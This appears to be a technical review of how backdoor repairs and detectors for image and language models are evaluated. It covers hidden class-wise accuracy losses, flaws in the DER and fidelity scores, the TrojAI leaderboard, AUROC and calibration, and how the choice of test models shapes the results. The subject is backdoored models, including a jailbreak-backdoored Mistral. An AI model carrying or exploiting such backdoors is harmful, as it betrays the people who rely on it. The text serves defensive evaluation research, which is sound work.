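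Averaging accuracy across classes can hide a loss in two ways. The first is dilution, which gets worse as the number of classes grows. If one of ten equally common classes loses 50 points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by 5 points. With 100 classes, it falls by only 0.5 points. The second is compensation, where gains in some classes offset losses in others. If one class loses 30 points and an equally common class gains 30, overall accuracy does not change.

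Song and colleagues tested six repairs on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. For each repair, they chose the setting with the highest overall accuracy among those that brought the ASR to 10% or less, and only then looked at individual classes. A conventional evaluation would choose the same way, so they did not pick settings that would exaggerate the effect. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results for all six repairs against BadNets and for two against Input-Aware. The repair D3 pushes the weights away from their backdoored values while preserving performance on clean data.

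| Attack | Repair | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fine-pruning | −0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 |
| BadNets | Fine-tuning | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| BadNets | ANP | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| BadNets | I-BAU | −4.60 | 17.25 | 29.00 |
| BadNets | D3 | −7.72 | 18.22 | 29.67 |
| BadNets | NAD | −8.98 | 21.98 | 30.33 |
| Input-Aware | Fine-pruning | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
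| Input-Aware | D3 | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |

ANP is one of the better repairs against BadNets by overall accuracy, but one class lost 52 points. That class accounts for only 0.52 points of the 1.91-point drop in overall accuracy. D3 lowered accuracy on the worst class of the Input-Aware model by about 25 points, even though the result looks almost perfect by the usual two metrics. Overall accuracy rose slightly, and the ASR fell to 0.05%. The 20 classes with the largest losses together lowered overall accuracy by 2.2 points, and the other 80 raised it by 2.9.

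The same thing happened on GTSRB, where it could matter more. I-BAU raised the Input-Aware model's overall accuracy by 0.69 points but lowered its accuracy on one kind of traffic sign by 25.19 points.

Averaging over classes instead of images does not help reveal tail losses. On GTSRB, where some signs are much more common than others, Song and colleagues also computed accuracy with every class weighted equally. It differed from ordinary accuracy by less than half a point on average and did not fall in 14 of 16 cases, although all 16 had a positive tail loss.

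### Which classes lose accuracy

ANP's 52-point loss was in the target class, and the same was true in all three runs of the repair. On CIFAR-10, the target class lost 15.53 points under ANP and the next worst class lost about 2. This suggests that ANP lowers the ASR partly by making the model less likely to output the target label, even for images that belong to that class. The standard ASR excludes those images, so it cannot detect this damage.

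Checking only the target class would still miss most of the damage. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was not the worst-affected class in any run. On CIFAR-100 with the Input-Aware attack, it was not among the 20 classes that lost the most accuracy.

Different repairs also tend to harm different classes. Song and colleagues compared the most affected 20% of classes for each pair of repairs and divided the number of classes in both sets by the number in either. On CIFAR-100 this ratio was never above 0.40. Two random sets of 20 classes would average about 0.11, so there is some overlap, but an evaluator can't list the fragile classes in advance and check only those.

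### Chance losses and missing controls

Some of the smaller class-wise losses may be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair has no systematic effect on any class but changes whether the model gets 10 of each class's images right, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The change in a class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of about √10 = 3.2 points. Among 100 classes, the largest loss would typically be about 8 points and the tail loss about 4.4.

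Fine-pruning's results on the Input-Aware model, 9.67 and 3.60 points, are close to those values. Losses of 25 and 52 points are far too large to explain this way. Averaging the worst-class loss over three runs, as Song and colleagues did, doesn't remove the bias, because the worst class is chosen separately in each run. A better method is to find the worst class on one half of the test images and measure its loss on the other half.

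Class-wise losses also use the backdoored model as their reference, so they can mislead in the same way as the overall drop. The Input-Aware model that D3 seemed to improve had a clean accuracy of only 63.57%, the lowest of the three CIFAR-100 models in the main comparison. A low starting accuracy leaves more room for gains, which can hide losses in other classes.

Song and colleagues did not run the repairs on clean twins, and Xu and colleagues compared twins only by overall accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether D3 would also lower a clean model's accuracy on some class by 25 points. ANP's damage to the target class is more likely to be specific to the backdoor, since a clean model has no target class.

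## Combining attack success and accuracy into one score

Ranking defenses by attack success rate (ASR) alone can favor those that ruin the model. Abad and colleagues tested defenses on CIFAR-100 against Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct and is hard to remove. AIBD and Metasift reduced ASR to very low levels, but clean accuracy fell below 10%. Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 22% and kept about 53% accuracy. It would rank below the other two on ASR, even though it was the only one that left a usable model.

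On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift brought the attack success rate to about 1% or less while keeping reasonable accuracy, roughly 66–80% depending on the network. The other defenses either left the backdoor working or, like I-BAU, NAD and ABL, reduced accuracy to almost nothing. Default settings may explain some of these accuracy losses.

Abad and colleagues also scored how consistent each defense's ASR was across datasets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and a defense called PDB were the most consistent, but the first two had near-zero accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB failed completely there. A model that always gives the same non-target label would get a perfect consistency score.

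A composite score combines attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy in one formula, so a defense scores lower if it reduces clean accuracy. BackdoorBench uses the defense effectiveness rating (DER), and the TrojAI program uses a score called fidelity.

### How the two scores work

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed DER alongside their repair method, FT-SAM, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. DER is calculated from the drop in ASR and the drop in clean accuracy, each measured as the value before repair minus the value after.

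A good repair has a large drop in ASR and a small drop in accuracy, so subtracting the second from the first gives a number between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 moves it to a scale from 0 to 1:

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1] / 2

The two max terms set negative drops to zero, so an increase in accuracy or ASR counts as no change. Many papers multiply the result by 100.

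Fidelity multiplies two fractions instead, the share of the ASR that the repair removed and the share of the accuracy that it kept:

fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × [accuracy after / accuracy before]

For language models, Reese and colleagues replace accuracy with the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

Suppose a backdoored model starts with 93% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100%. These are the scores for several possible outcomes:

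| Outcome | Accuracy after | ASR after | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 93% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| The model is ruined | 10% | 0% | 0.585 | 0.11 |
| ASR halves at no cost | 93% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Thorough but costly repair | 80% | 2% | 0.925 | 0.843 |
| Gentle but incomplete repair | 93% | 15% | 0.925 | 0.85 |

For the thorough repair, the calculations are:

DER = (0.98 − 0.13 + 1) / 2 = 0.925

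fidelity = 0.98 × (80 / 93) = 0.843

DER gives the ruined model a higher score than doing nothing, because it subtracts an 83-point loss of accuracy from a 100-point drop in ASR. Fidelity also gives it a higher score than doing nothing, but one close to zero, because it multiplies by a small fraction.

The two scores agree much better on good repairs. If the ASR starts at 100%, s is the ASR left and a is the fraction of accuracy lost, then

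fidelity = (1 − s)(1 − a) = 1 − s − a + sa

For a model that starts near 100% accuracy, 2 × DER − 1 is about 1 − s − a. This differs from fidelity only by the product sa, which is tiny when both s and a are small. The choice between DER and fidelity therefore matters mostly for repairs that leave s or a large.

Setting both drops to zero in a printed DER formula must give 0.5, the score for doing nothing, so this is a quick way to check the formula. Printed scores can also be wrong. The FT-SAM paper lists a DER of 96.06 for one fine-tuned model in one table and 93.98 in another, although the model's accuracy and ASR after repair are the same in both. The second table has the wrong starting values for SIG, the attack used on that model, and the values for the attacks after SIG are shifted by one column.

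### The exchange rate between accuracy and attack success

DER weights a point of accuracy and a point of ASR equally, so the thorough and gentle repairs above tie. Their Fidelity scores differ by less than 0.01. Yet the thorough repair passes a 5% cut-off on ASR, while the gentle one fails even a 10% cut-off, and the thorough repair misclassifies almost three times as many ordinary images as the gentle one.

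Near-ties like this also occur in practice. These are averages over eight attacks on Tiny ImageNet from Zhu and colleagues, with fidelity calculated from the averages:

| Repair | Accuracy | ASR | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.35% | 89.64% | 0.5 | 0 |
| ANP | 42.27% | 14.05% | 0.808 | 0.633 |
| Fine-pruning | 48.23% | 21.04% | 0.802 | 0.655 |

ANP scores slightly better on DER, and fine-pruning scores slightly better on fidelity. Fidelity penalizes ANP more because ANP's 14-point drop in accuracy is a quarter of the model's original accuracy on this hard dataset.

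Whether equal weights make sense depends on how often an attacker will use the trigger and how much harm an attack does. Suppose a share q of inputs carry the trigger, a successful attack costs h and an ordinary error costs c. Then an extra point of ASR costs q × h and a lost point of accuracy costs (1 − q) × c. These are equal when

h / c = (1 − q) / q

If 1% of inputs carry the trigger, equal weights on attack success and accuracy are right only when a successful attack is 99 times as harmful as an ordinary error. That ratio may be too low for a face-recognition lock and far too high for an app that sorts holiday photos. Neither score lets users adjust the weights to suit the application.

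### Ruined models and weak attacks

DER subtracts accuracy in percentage points, so ruining a model lowers the score less on a harder dataset. Suppose a backdoored model has an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 58% on Tiny ImageNet, which is about what a clean model gets. If a "repair" makes it give every image the same non-target label, accuracy falls to 0.5% and DER is 0.71. A repair that removes 40 points of ASR without any loss of accuracy scores only 0.70. A repair that takes the ASR from 100% to 0% cannot score below 0.5, however much accuracy it loses.

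The FT-SAM paper reports less extreme cases. On a CIFAR-10 model attacked with SIG, ABL reduced the ASR from 97.87% to zero but lowered accuracy from 84.49% to 48.06%, for a DER of 0.807. On a model attacked with Blended, NAD reduced the ASR from 97.71% to 55.04% and lost 1.35 points of accuracy, for a DER of 0.707. Neither is a good repair, but ABL has the higher DER even though it leaves a model that gets more than half of ordinary images wrong.

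Wu and colleagues define a second composite for BackdoorBench, the robust improvement rate (RIR), which penalizes ruined models much more. It replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in robust accuracy:

RIR = [max(0, gain in robust accuracy) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1] / 2

If the ruined CIFAR-10 model labels every image "cat" and the target class is "airplane", it gets 1,000 of the 9,000 triggered images right, so its robust accuracy rises from 0% to 11%. Its clean accuracy falls by 83 points, and its RIR is 0.14, far below the 0.5 that an unrepaired model scores. RIR also distinguishes between two repairs that both reach an ASR of 0% when only one restores the correct labels.

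A different problem is that weak attacks limit how high DER can go. The drop in ASR can't exceed the ASR before repair, so

highest possible DER = (1 + ASR before repair) / 2

In the Tiny ImageNet experiments, an all-to-all attack had an ASR of only 27.81% before repair, so the highest possible DER was 0.639. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.09% and scored 0.610, compared with 0.977 for ordinary BadNets, mostly because the all-to-all attack's initial ASR was so low. An average DER over several attacks is therefore comparable only with averages over the same backdoored models.

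### Gains in accuracy that DER hides

Zhu and colleagues say they set negative drops to zero because accuracy and ASR rarely increase after a defense. But in their main CIFAR-10 comparison, FT-SAM raised accuracy for four of the ten attacks, twice by more than six points.

Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard to count how often this clipping hides an apparent gain in accuracy. They covered five repairs: fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU. Clipping hid a gain in 13 of 15 cases for the three attacks whose models the benchmark under-trains, and in none of the 25 cases for five attacks with adequately trained models.

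Each leaderboard case is a single trained model, but repeated runs gave a similar result. Clipping hid a gain in 58 of 65 runs on under-trained models and in 13 of 195 on healthy ones, and all 13 used fine-pruning. It also hid a gain in 22 of 25 runs on models backdoored with SIG, an attack that itself lowers accuracy.

The clipping helps here by preventing a repair from scoring higher for finishing the training that the benchmark cut short, but it also makes the repair appear to lose no accuracy. Removing the max term would make the scores more misleading. On the WaNet models, it would raise the average DER of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD by about 0.015 because the attacker trained the models poorly.

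Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the drop in accuracy from a well-trained clean model instead. On WaNet, this shows a loss of accuracy that the clipped formula misses. The average drop for those three repairs is 0.59 points with the benchmark's training schedule and 0.77 with the corrected one, so the schedule hardly matters.

Clipping also makes the order of averaging matter. The paper reports an average DER of 96.62 for FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, but the mean of the ten separate DERs is 96.39. The published number matches the DER computed from the average accuracy and average ASR. Averaging first lets large gains on some attacks cancel losses on others before clipping. The difference is small here but could decide a close ranking, so a paper should state which average it uses.

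### When there is little attack success to remove

Fidelity divides by the ASR before repair, so it doesn't work for clean models. Suppose a clean model misclassifies 72 of 9,000 triggered images as the target class, an ASR of 0.8%. The first factor of fidelity is 0.5 if a repair lowers the count to 36 and −1 if it raises the count to 144, even though there was no backdoor to remove. If the starting count were zero, the score would be undefined.

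DER can still be computed for a clean model, but in this example it can't exceed 0.504 and is roughly 0.5 minus half the accuracy loss. Reporting the accuracy loss itself is simpler.

A negative fidelity is also misleading on backdoored models. If a repair raises the ASR from 50% to 75% and leaves accuracy at 93%, fidelity is −0.5. If it also cuts accuracy to 10%, fidelity rises to −0.05, so the extra damage improves the score.

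Both scores also assume that a perfect repair brings the ASR to zero, which is wrong when a clean model has a high ASR. In the jailbreak example from the section on language models, the original Mistral model complied with 83.2% of harmful requests, and the backdoored one complied with 89.8% when the trigger was present. A repair that restored the original model exactly, with no loss of general ability, would get a fidelity of 0.07 and a DER of 0.53. Subtracting the original model's ASR from the ASR before repair in fidelity's denominator would fix this:

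(89.8 − 83.2) / (89.8 − 83.2) = 1

With such a small denominator, however, a few changed responses would move the score a lot.

### The TrojAI language-model leaderboard

The final TrojAI report shows seven entries submitted between October and December 2024 in a round on repairing language models. The best listed fidelity was 0.52. The last column below is the highest value the formula allows, given the average ASR left after repair.

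| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU, backdoored models | Listed fidelity | Highest possible by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 0.579 | 0.520 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 58.6% | 0.534 | 0.507 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 76.1% | 0.591 | 0.455 | 0.239 |
| 4 | 77.3% | 0.590 | 0.447 | 0.228 |
| 5 | 75.5% | 0.555 | 0.418 | 0.245 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 0.251 | 0.298 | 0.595 |
| 7 | 58.3% | 0.234 | 0.224 | 0.418 |

The limit holds because no model can start with an ASR above 100%, so the fraction of ASR removed is at most 1 minus the ASR left. This also holds for an average over models. The other factor can exceed 1 only if the repair raised the MMLU score. To reach 0.520, the first entry would have had to raise MMLU by more than half, which is implausible for a repair. The top five scores therefore can't come from applying the published formula to the backdoored models alone.

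The listed fidelity scores may also include clean models. The leaderboard gives average MMLU scores for backdoored models, clean models and all models together, and these imply four backdoored models for every three clean ones. One possible rule averages fidelity over both kinds and counts the ASR of every clean model as fully removed. This rule reproduces all seven listed scores to within 0.014 if the models started with an average MMLU of 0.60 and the backdoored ones with an average ASR of 81%.

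This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and the two starting values are fitted to them. If it is right, a program that changed nothing would score 3/7, or 0.43, which is more than entry 5 scored. The best entry's fidelity on the backdoored models alone would be about 0.18. Reporting scores for backdoored and clean models separately would avoid the problem.

The combined score also gives credit for guessing. Entry 6 had the lowest ASR, but its MMLU score was 0.251, no better than guessing. If the models started at 0.60, the ratio of the two MMLU scores would still count this as keeping 42% of their ability. Subtracting 0.25, the score expected from guessing, from both scores before dividing would reduce the ratio to almost zero.

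### One score or a plot

Wu and colleagues summarize their benchmark's thousands of results in a heat map of DER, with one colored cell for each combination of attack and defense. The map shows that most defenses score much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three easier datasets. It doesn't show whether those defenses left more backdoors working on Tiny ImageNet or reduced the models' accuracy more.

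In the FT-SAM paper's Tiny ImageNet averages, fine-tuning lost only 0.6 points of accuracy but left an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.8%, while ABL left an ASR of 3.7% but lost 8.7 points of accuracy. A model's owner would still need to remove the backdoor in the first case and recover accuracy in the second.

Wu and colleagues also plot clean accuracy against ASR, with one mark for each attack and defense. The best results are in the top left corner, where accuracy is high and ASR is low. When two repairs start from the same backdoored model, one is clearly better if its mark is both higher and further left. If its mark is higher but further right, the choice depends on whether the owner cares more about accuracy or ASR. A composite score applies the same trade-off for every owner. On this plot, repairs of the same model with equal DER lie on a straight diagonal line as long as accuracy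 and ASR both fall, and the thorough and gentle repairs above are on one such line.

A composite score is more useful when a program has to choose automatically, such as when it sorts a leaderboard or picks the repair setting with the best DER. Even then, a limit on one metric is often easier to justify. An evaluator could exclude every repair that loses more than 3 points of accuracy and rank the rest by ASR. A repair that ruins the model's accuracy could then never rank first, and readers with other priorities could change the limit. But the limit would exclude a repair that loses 3.1 points even if it removed the backdoor far better than one that loses 2.9.

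Averages can mislead with either approach. In the BadNets experiments by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse had the lowest average DER of eight repair methods, 0.836. It removed the backdoor from eight of eleven models, and eight good repairs and three unchanged models would average about 0.836. ABL scored higher, at 0.929, although it destroyed all eleven clean twins. An owner repairing a model as a precaution would probably still prefer Neural Cleanse.

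Anyone can calculate DER and fidelity from the accuracy and ASR before and after repair, but can't recover those four numbers from the composites. A paper that reports a composite should therefore also print all four numbers for each model.

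## Scoring a detector over a population of models

A detector can be right about one model by luck, so evaluators have to test it on a population of backdoored and clean models. If the detector gives each model a suspicion score, the usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 if the detector separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 if it guesses.

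### Models or inputs

Papers use the name AUROC for scores computed over whole models and for scores computed over single inputs. AUROC over models measures how well a detector tells backdoored models from clean ones. AUROC over inputs measures how well it picks out triggered prompts or images given to a model that the evaluator already knows is backdoored.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, scored whole models that locate and label objects in photographs. Such a model makes many tentative predictions before it produces the final ones. Their method, DistScan, counts how often each class appears among the tentative predictions on clean photographs and compares the result with the class frequencies in the training data. Backdoor training tends to make the two differ. They calculated twelve AUROCs, each from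 18 backdoored models and 18 clean ones, and the results ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scored inputs rather than models. It reports AUROCs of 0.987 to 0.992 for detecting triggered inputs in a backdoored language model at several stages of training.

We can't conclude that the second method is the better detector, because it was never tested on classifying models as backdoored or clean. Testing more prompts on the same model also gives little evidence of how well the method would work on another model.

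A detector that scores well on individual inputs may still be unreliable for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the detector UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered inputs while flagging 5% of clean ones. Suppose an evaluator tested a clean model on 100 independent clean prompts and treated any flagged prompt as proof of a backdoor. At the 5% rate, the chance of wrongly flagging the model would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

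The TrojAI program produced scores over models and scores over inputs for one set of language models. Reese and colleagues report that four teams' detectors reached an AUROC of 1.0 over the test models. In a separate experiment on 40 models built for the same round, researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to recognize inputs that set off the backdoor. The classifiers had a median AUROC of 0.993 over inputs when using the best layer for each backdoor. But they learned from labeled examples containing the real trigger, and someone inspecting an unknown model does not have such examples.

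### Computing an AUROC by hand

Suppose a detector gives these scores to five backdoored and five clean models:

| Backdoored model's score | Clean models that score lower |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 3 |

The clean models score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. There are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model scores higher in 22 of them:

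AUROC = 22 / 25 = 0.88

A tie would count as half.

The name comes from another way to compute the same number, as the area under a curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate (TPR) against the false-positive rate (FPR) as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. Each time the threshold passes a clean model's score, the curve moves right by one fifth. The TPR at those five steps is 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is their average, again 0.88.

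An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank clean models above backdoored ones. In the DistScan experiments, an earlier method called MIA had an AUROC of 0.00 against an attack that makes the model report objects that are not there. Reversing MIA's scores would raise that to 1.00, but it would also lower the AUROC against another attack on the same dataset and network from 0.91 to 0.09. Someone inspecting an unknown model therefore cannot tell whether a high score points to a backdoored model or a clean one.

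A reversed ranking is still useful if the direction is stable and the detector can learn it from labeled models. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) treated each weight in a network as a detector and computed its AUROC over the training models. They then trained a classifier on the 1,000 weights whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction.

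### Cross-entropy and the Brier score

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. If a detector's score is supposed to be the probability that a model is backdoored, an evaluator can also check the probability itself. Two common measures do this, and for both of them lower is better:

- Cross-entropy is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer.
- The Brier score is (1 − q)².

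The evaluator averages either one over all the models.

| Probability given to the correct answer | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

A detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of ln(2), or 0.693, and a wrong answer given with a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 2.30. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so a single confident mistake raises the average Brier score much less than it raises the average cross-entropy.

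TrojAI's early goal was a cross-entropy of ln(2)/2, or about 0.347 (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021, *TOP*). A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 71% every time would just reach it. The number of mistakes the goal allows depends on the detector's confidence. A detector that always answers with 90% confidence can misclassify about 11% of the models, while one that always answers with 99% confidence can misclassify only about 7%.

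Changing the ten scores from the example above shows how differently the three measures react:

| Change to the scores | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Halve every score | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Raise the clean model at 0.70 to 0.9999 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| Raise it, then limit all scores to between 0.03 and 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Replace every score with 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

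Halving the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.88. But no model then scores above 0.475, so a user who flags models above 0.5 would miss every backdoor. Raising one clean model's score to 0.9999 makes the cross-entropy much worse than that of a detector that always outputs 0.5, even though the other nine scores are as good as before. Clipping the scores, which means limiting their range, then removes almost half of the cross-entropy without making the detector any better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones.

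### Why TrojAI moved to AUROC

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors' probabilities were often on the correct side of 0.5 but poorly calibrated. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the models it gives a probability of 0.8 are backdoored. The teams spent a lot of time on calibration and soon learned to clip their probabilities. The program eventually made AUROC its main metric, so that the ranking would reflect how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones.

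The change meant that the main score no longer rewarded calibration. Huster and Ekwedike show how much calibration can improve without affecting AUROC. Their method, TOP, finds small changes that fool a model on one image and measures how often they also fool it on other images, which happens more in backdoored models. They tested it on 40 small clothing-image classifiers and used a few labeled models to convert its raw scores into probabilities. As the number of labeled models rose from one to ten, cross-entropy fell from 0.382, which missed TrojAI's goal, to 0.275, which met it, while AUROC stayed at 0.962.

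The two metrics can also disagree about which detector is better. In TrojAI's image-classification round of February 2021, only two teams had detectors that did reasonably well on both:

| Team | Detectors | Mean cross-entropy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 10 | 0.326 | 0.902 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 4 | 0.368 | 0.912 |

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers is ahead on cross-entropy and its average meets the goal, while TrinitySRITrojAI is slightly ahead on AUROC and its average does not.

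In a later round on malware classifiers, a detector based on statistics of the models' weights had an AUROC of 0.72, so it ranked models clearly better than chance. But its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than if it had given every model a probability of 0.5. The detector would have been little help to someone with a single suspicious model, because its probabilities were unreliable and a ranking is of little use without other models to compare.

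The program's analysts used both metrics to choose which detectors to study, by default requiring a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUROC of at least 0.85. Publishing both is sensible whenever a detector outputs probabilities. Neither gives the number of false alarms at a particular threshold, which has to be measured separately.

### Checking for overfitting to the leaderboard

TrojAI divided the models in each round into training, test, and holdout sets. Teams received the training models, each labeled as clean or backdoored. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test models on its own servers and let teams submit a detector for scoring roughly every 12 hours. Repeated scoring reveals information about the hidden test models, because a team can keep whichever changes happen to raise its score. NIST therefore also kept the holdout set hidden and ran only the best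 detectors on it during the round.

Reese and colleagues compared detectors' scores on the training, test and holdout sets for the February 2021 round. Many detectors did better on the training models than on the other two sets, but their test scores were not clearly better than their holdout scores. A team that had fitted its detector to the leaderboard would do better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they found no clear sign of such fitting.

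Three of one team's early submissions overfit in the more ordinary way, doing very well on the training models and poorly on both withheld sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on both withheld sets, and it met the program's goal. This comparison covers only a few teams in one round. When the program's analysts later combined several detectors, test scores improved but holdout results were mixed.

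A holdout set can't show whether a detector will work on models built in another way, because the holdout models come from the same process as the test models. To check that, the evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round and poorly in the others. Huster and Ekwedike did the same test with TOP. Its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.87 when the training and test models came from the same round, and from 0.68 to 0.88 when they came from different rounds.

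The number of labeled models also matters. The seven TrojAI rounds that Huster and colleagues used each had between 120 and 288 training models. An owner who downloads one model rarely has a similar collection of labeled models built in the same way. TrojAI later made its rounds more realistic by releasing fewer training models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored.

### How precise an AUROC is

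An AUROC from a small set of models is very uncertain. A common approximation, the Hanley–McNeil formula, gives its standard error. With A for the AUROC, b for the number of backdoored models and c for the number of clean ones, it is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (b − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (c − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (b × c)}

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.90 with ten models of each kind, the calculation is

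SE = √[(0.09 + 9 × 0.0082 + 9 × 0.0426) / 100] = 0.074

The standard error shrinks as the number of models grows:

| Models of each kind | Standard error at AUROC 0.90 | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | ±0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | ±0.11 |
| 50 | 0.03 | ±0.06 |
| 100 | 0.02 | ±0.05 |

With ten models of each kind, a detector with a measured AUROC of 0.90 could plausibly have a true AUROC of 0.75. The worked example has only five of each, which gives a standard error of 0.12, so we can conclude little more from its AUROC of 0.88 than that the detector is better than guessing.

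The formula gives a standard error of zero when the AUROC is exactly 1, which is as misleading as the zero margin of error for an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. Five of DistScan's twelve AUROCs were below 0.98, and the rest were 0.99 or 1.00. With 18 models of each kind, most of these differences are too small to show that DistScan handles some attacks better than others.

The formula also assumes that the models are independent. DistScan's evaluation compared the same 18 clean models with backdoored models from three attacks, so one odd clean model would affect three of the AUROCs. Models fine-tuned from the same original model may also resemble each other more than models from different suppliers.

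Comparing two detectors takes a slightly different calculation, because both are usually run on the same models and tend to do poorly on the same ones. An evaluator can draw a new set of models at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then recompute both AUROCs and record the difference. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies. The gap of 0.01 between the two teams in February 2021 would need this check, since each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02 if half of the round's 288 models were backdoored.

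### How the mix of models sets the score

Even a very precise AUROC describes only the kind of models in the test. For each backdoored model, take the share of clean models that score lower. The AUROC is the average of those shares. If a test set contains easy and hard backdoors and a fraction w of them are easy, then

AUROC = w × (AUROC on easy backdoors) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on hard backdoors)

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on easy backdoors and 0.60 on hard ones. Its overall score is 0.95 if 90% of the backdoors are easy, 0.80 if half are, and 0.64 if only 10% are. The evaluator sets that share when building the test set, so the same detector can look excellent or little better than chance.

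The performance of real detectors also varies with the type of trigger. In TrojAI's third round, TOP had an AUROC of 0.90 on models with colored-polygon triggers, 0.79 on models with photo-filter triggers, and 0.83 on both groups combined.

Published test sets tend to favor backdoors that work well. In the DistScan tests, Wang and colleagues kept only models on which the attack had almost completely succeeded. DistScan's average AUROC was 0.97 in the main experiments and 0.87 over 18 further combinations of attacks and networks.

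### Fewer poisoned images

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tested detectors on the hardest version of each attack by poisoning as little data as they could while keeping the attack effective. They compared their results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with those in the papers that had introduced the detectors:

| Detector | Detection accuracy, 5% poisoned (original paper) | Detection accuracy, 0.1% poisoned |
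|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 95% | 54% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 72% |

The figures come from different laboratories, so the poisoning rate may not explain the whole drop. The results at 0.1% come from only ten backdoored models, with five runs of the detector on each. If the runs on each model mostly agree, the standard error of the 72% is about 14 points, compared with about 6 points for 50 independent models.

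Yang and colleagues counted a detection only if the method also named the correct target class, and at this setting BTI-DBF flagged every clean model as well. Its 72% therefore mostly measures how well it guesses the target class of a model it would have flagged anyway.

The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking of detectors. The next table averages the researchers' results on CIFAR-10 for two groups of four attacks. The simpler group contains BadNets, Blended, a faint chessboard pattern and a single altered pixel, and the harder group contains WaNet, Input-Aware, BPP and the label-consistent attack. MMBD looks for a class that an artificial input can make the model choose by an unusually wide margin. MMBD-CSO is the researchers' own version of MMBD, which suppresses the features that normally identify that class.

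| Detector | Simpler triggers | Harder attacks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| Neural Cleanse | 93% | 18% | 55% |
| MMBD | 95% | 49% | 72% |
| MMBD-CSO | 98% | 71% | 85% |

UNICORN and Neural Cleanse look equally good overall across the eight attacks, but Neural Cleanse finds nearly all of the simpler backdoors and few of the others, while UNICORN finds about half of each group. A benchmark with only the simpler backdoors would clearly favor Neural Cleanse, and one with only the others would clearly favor UNICORN.

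A backdoor that works on only one source class is often harder to detect than one that works on all of them. At a 5% poisoning rate, MMBD detected 90% of WaNet backdoors that sent every class to the target, but none of those that worked on only one source class.

### Different training

How hard the attacker trains the model on the poisoned data also matters. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) points out that benchmarks usually draw their training settings from a range of typical values. For example, one TrojAI round contained 420 language models with 197 different trigger phrases, but all the models had poisoning rates between 1% and 10% and learning rates that differed by at most a factor of four.

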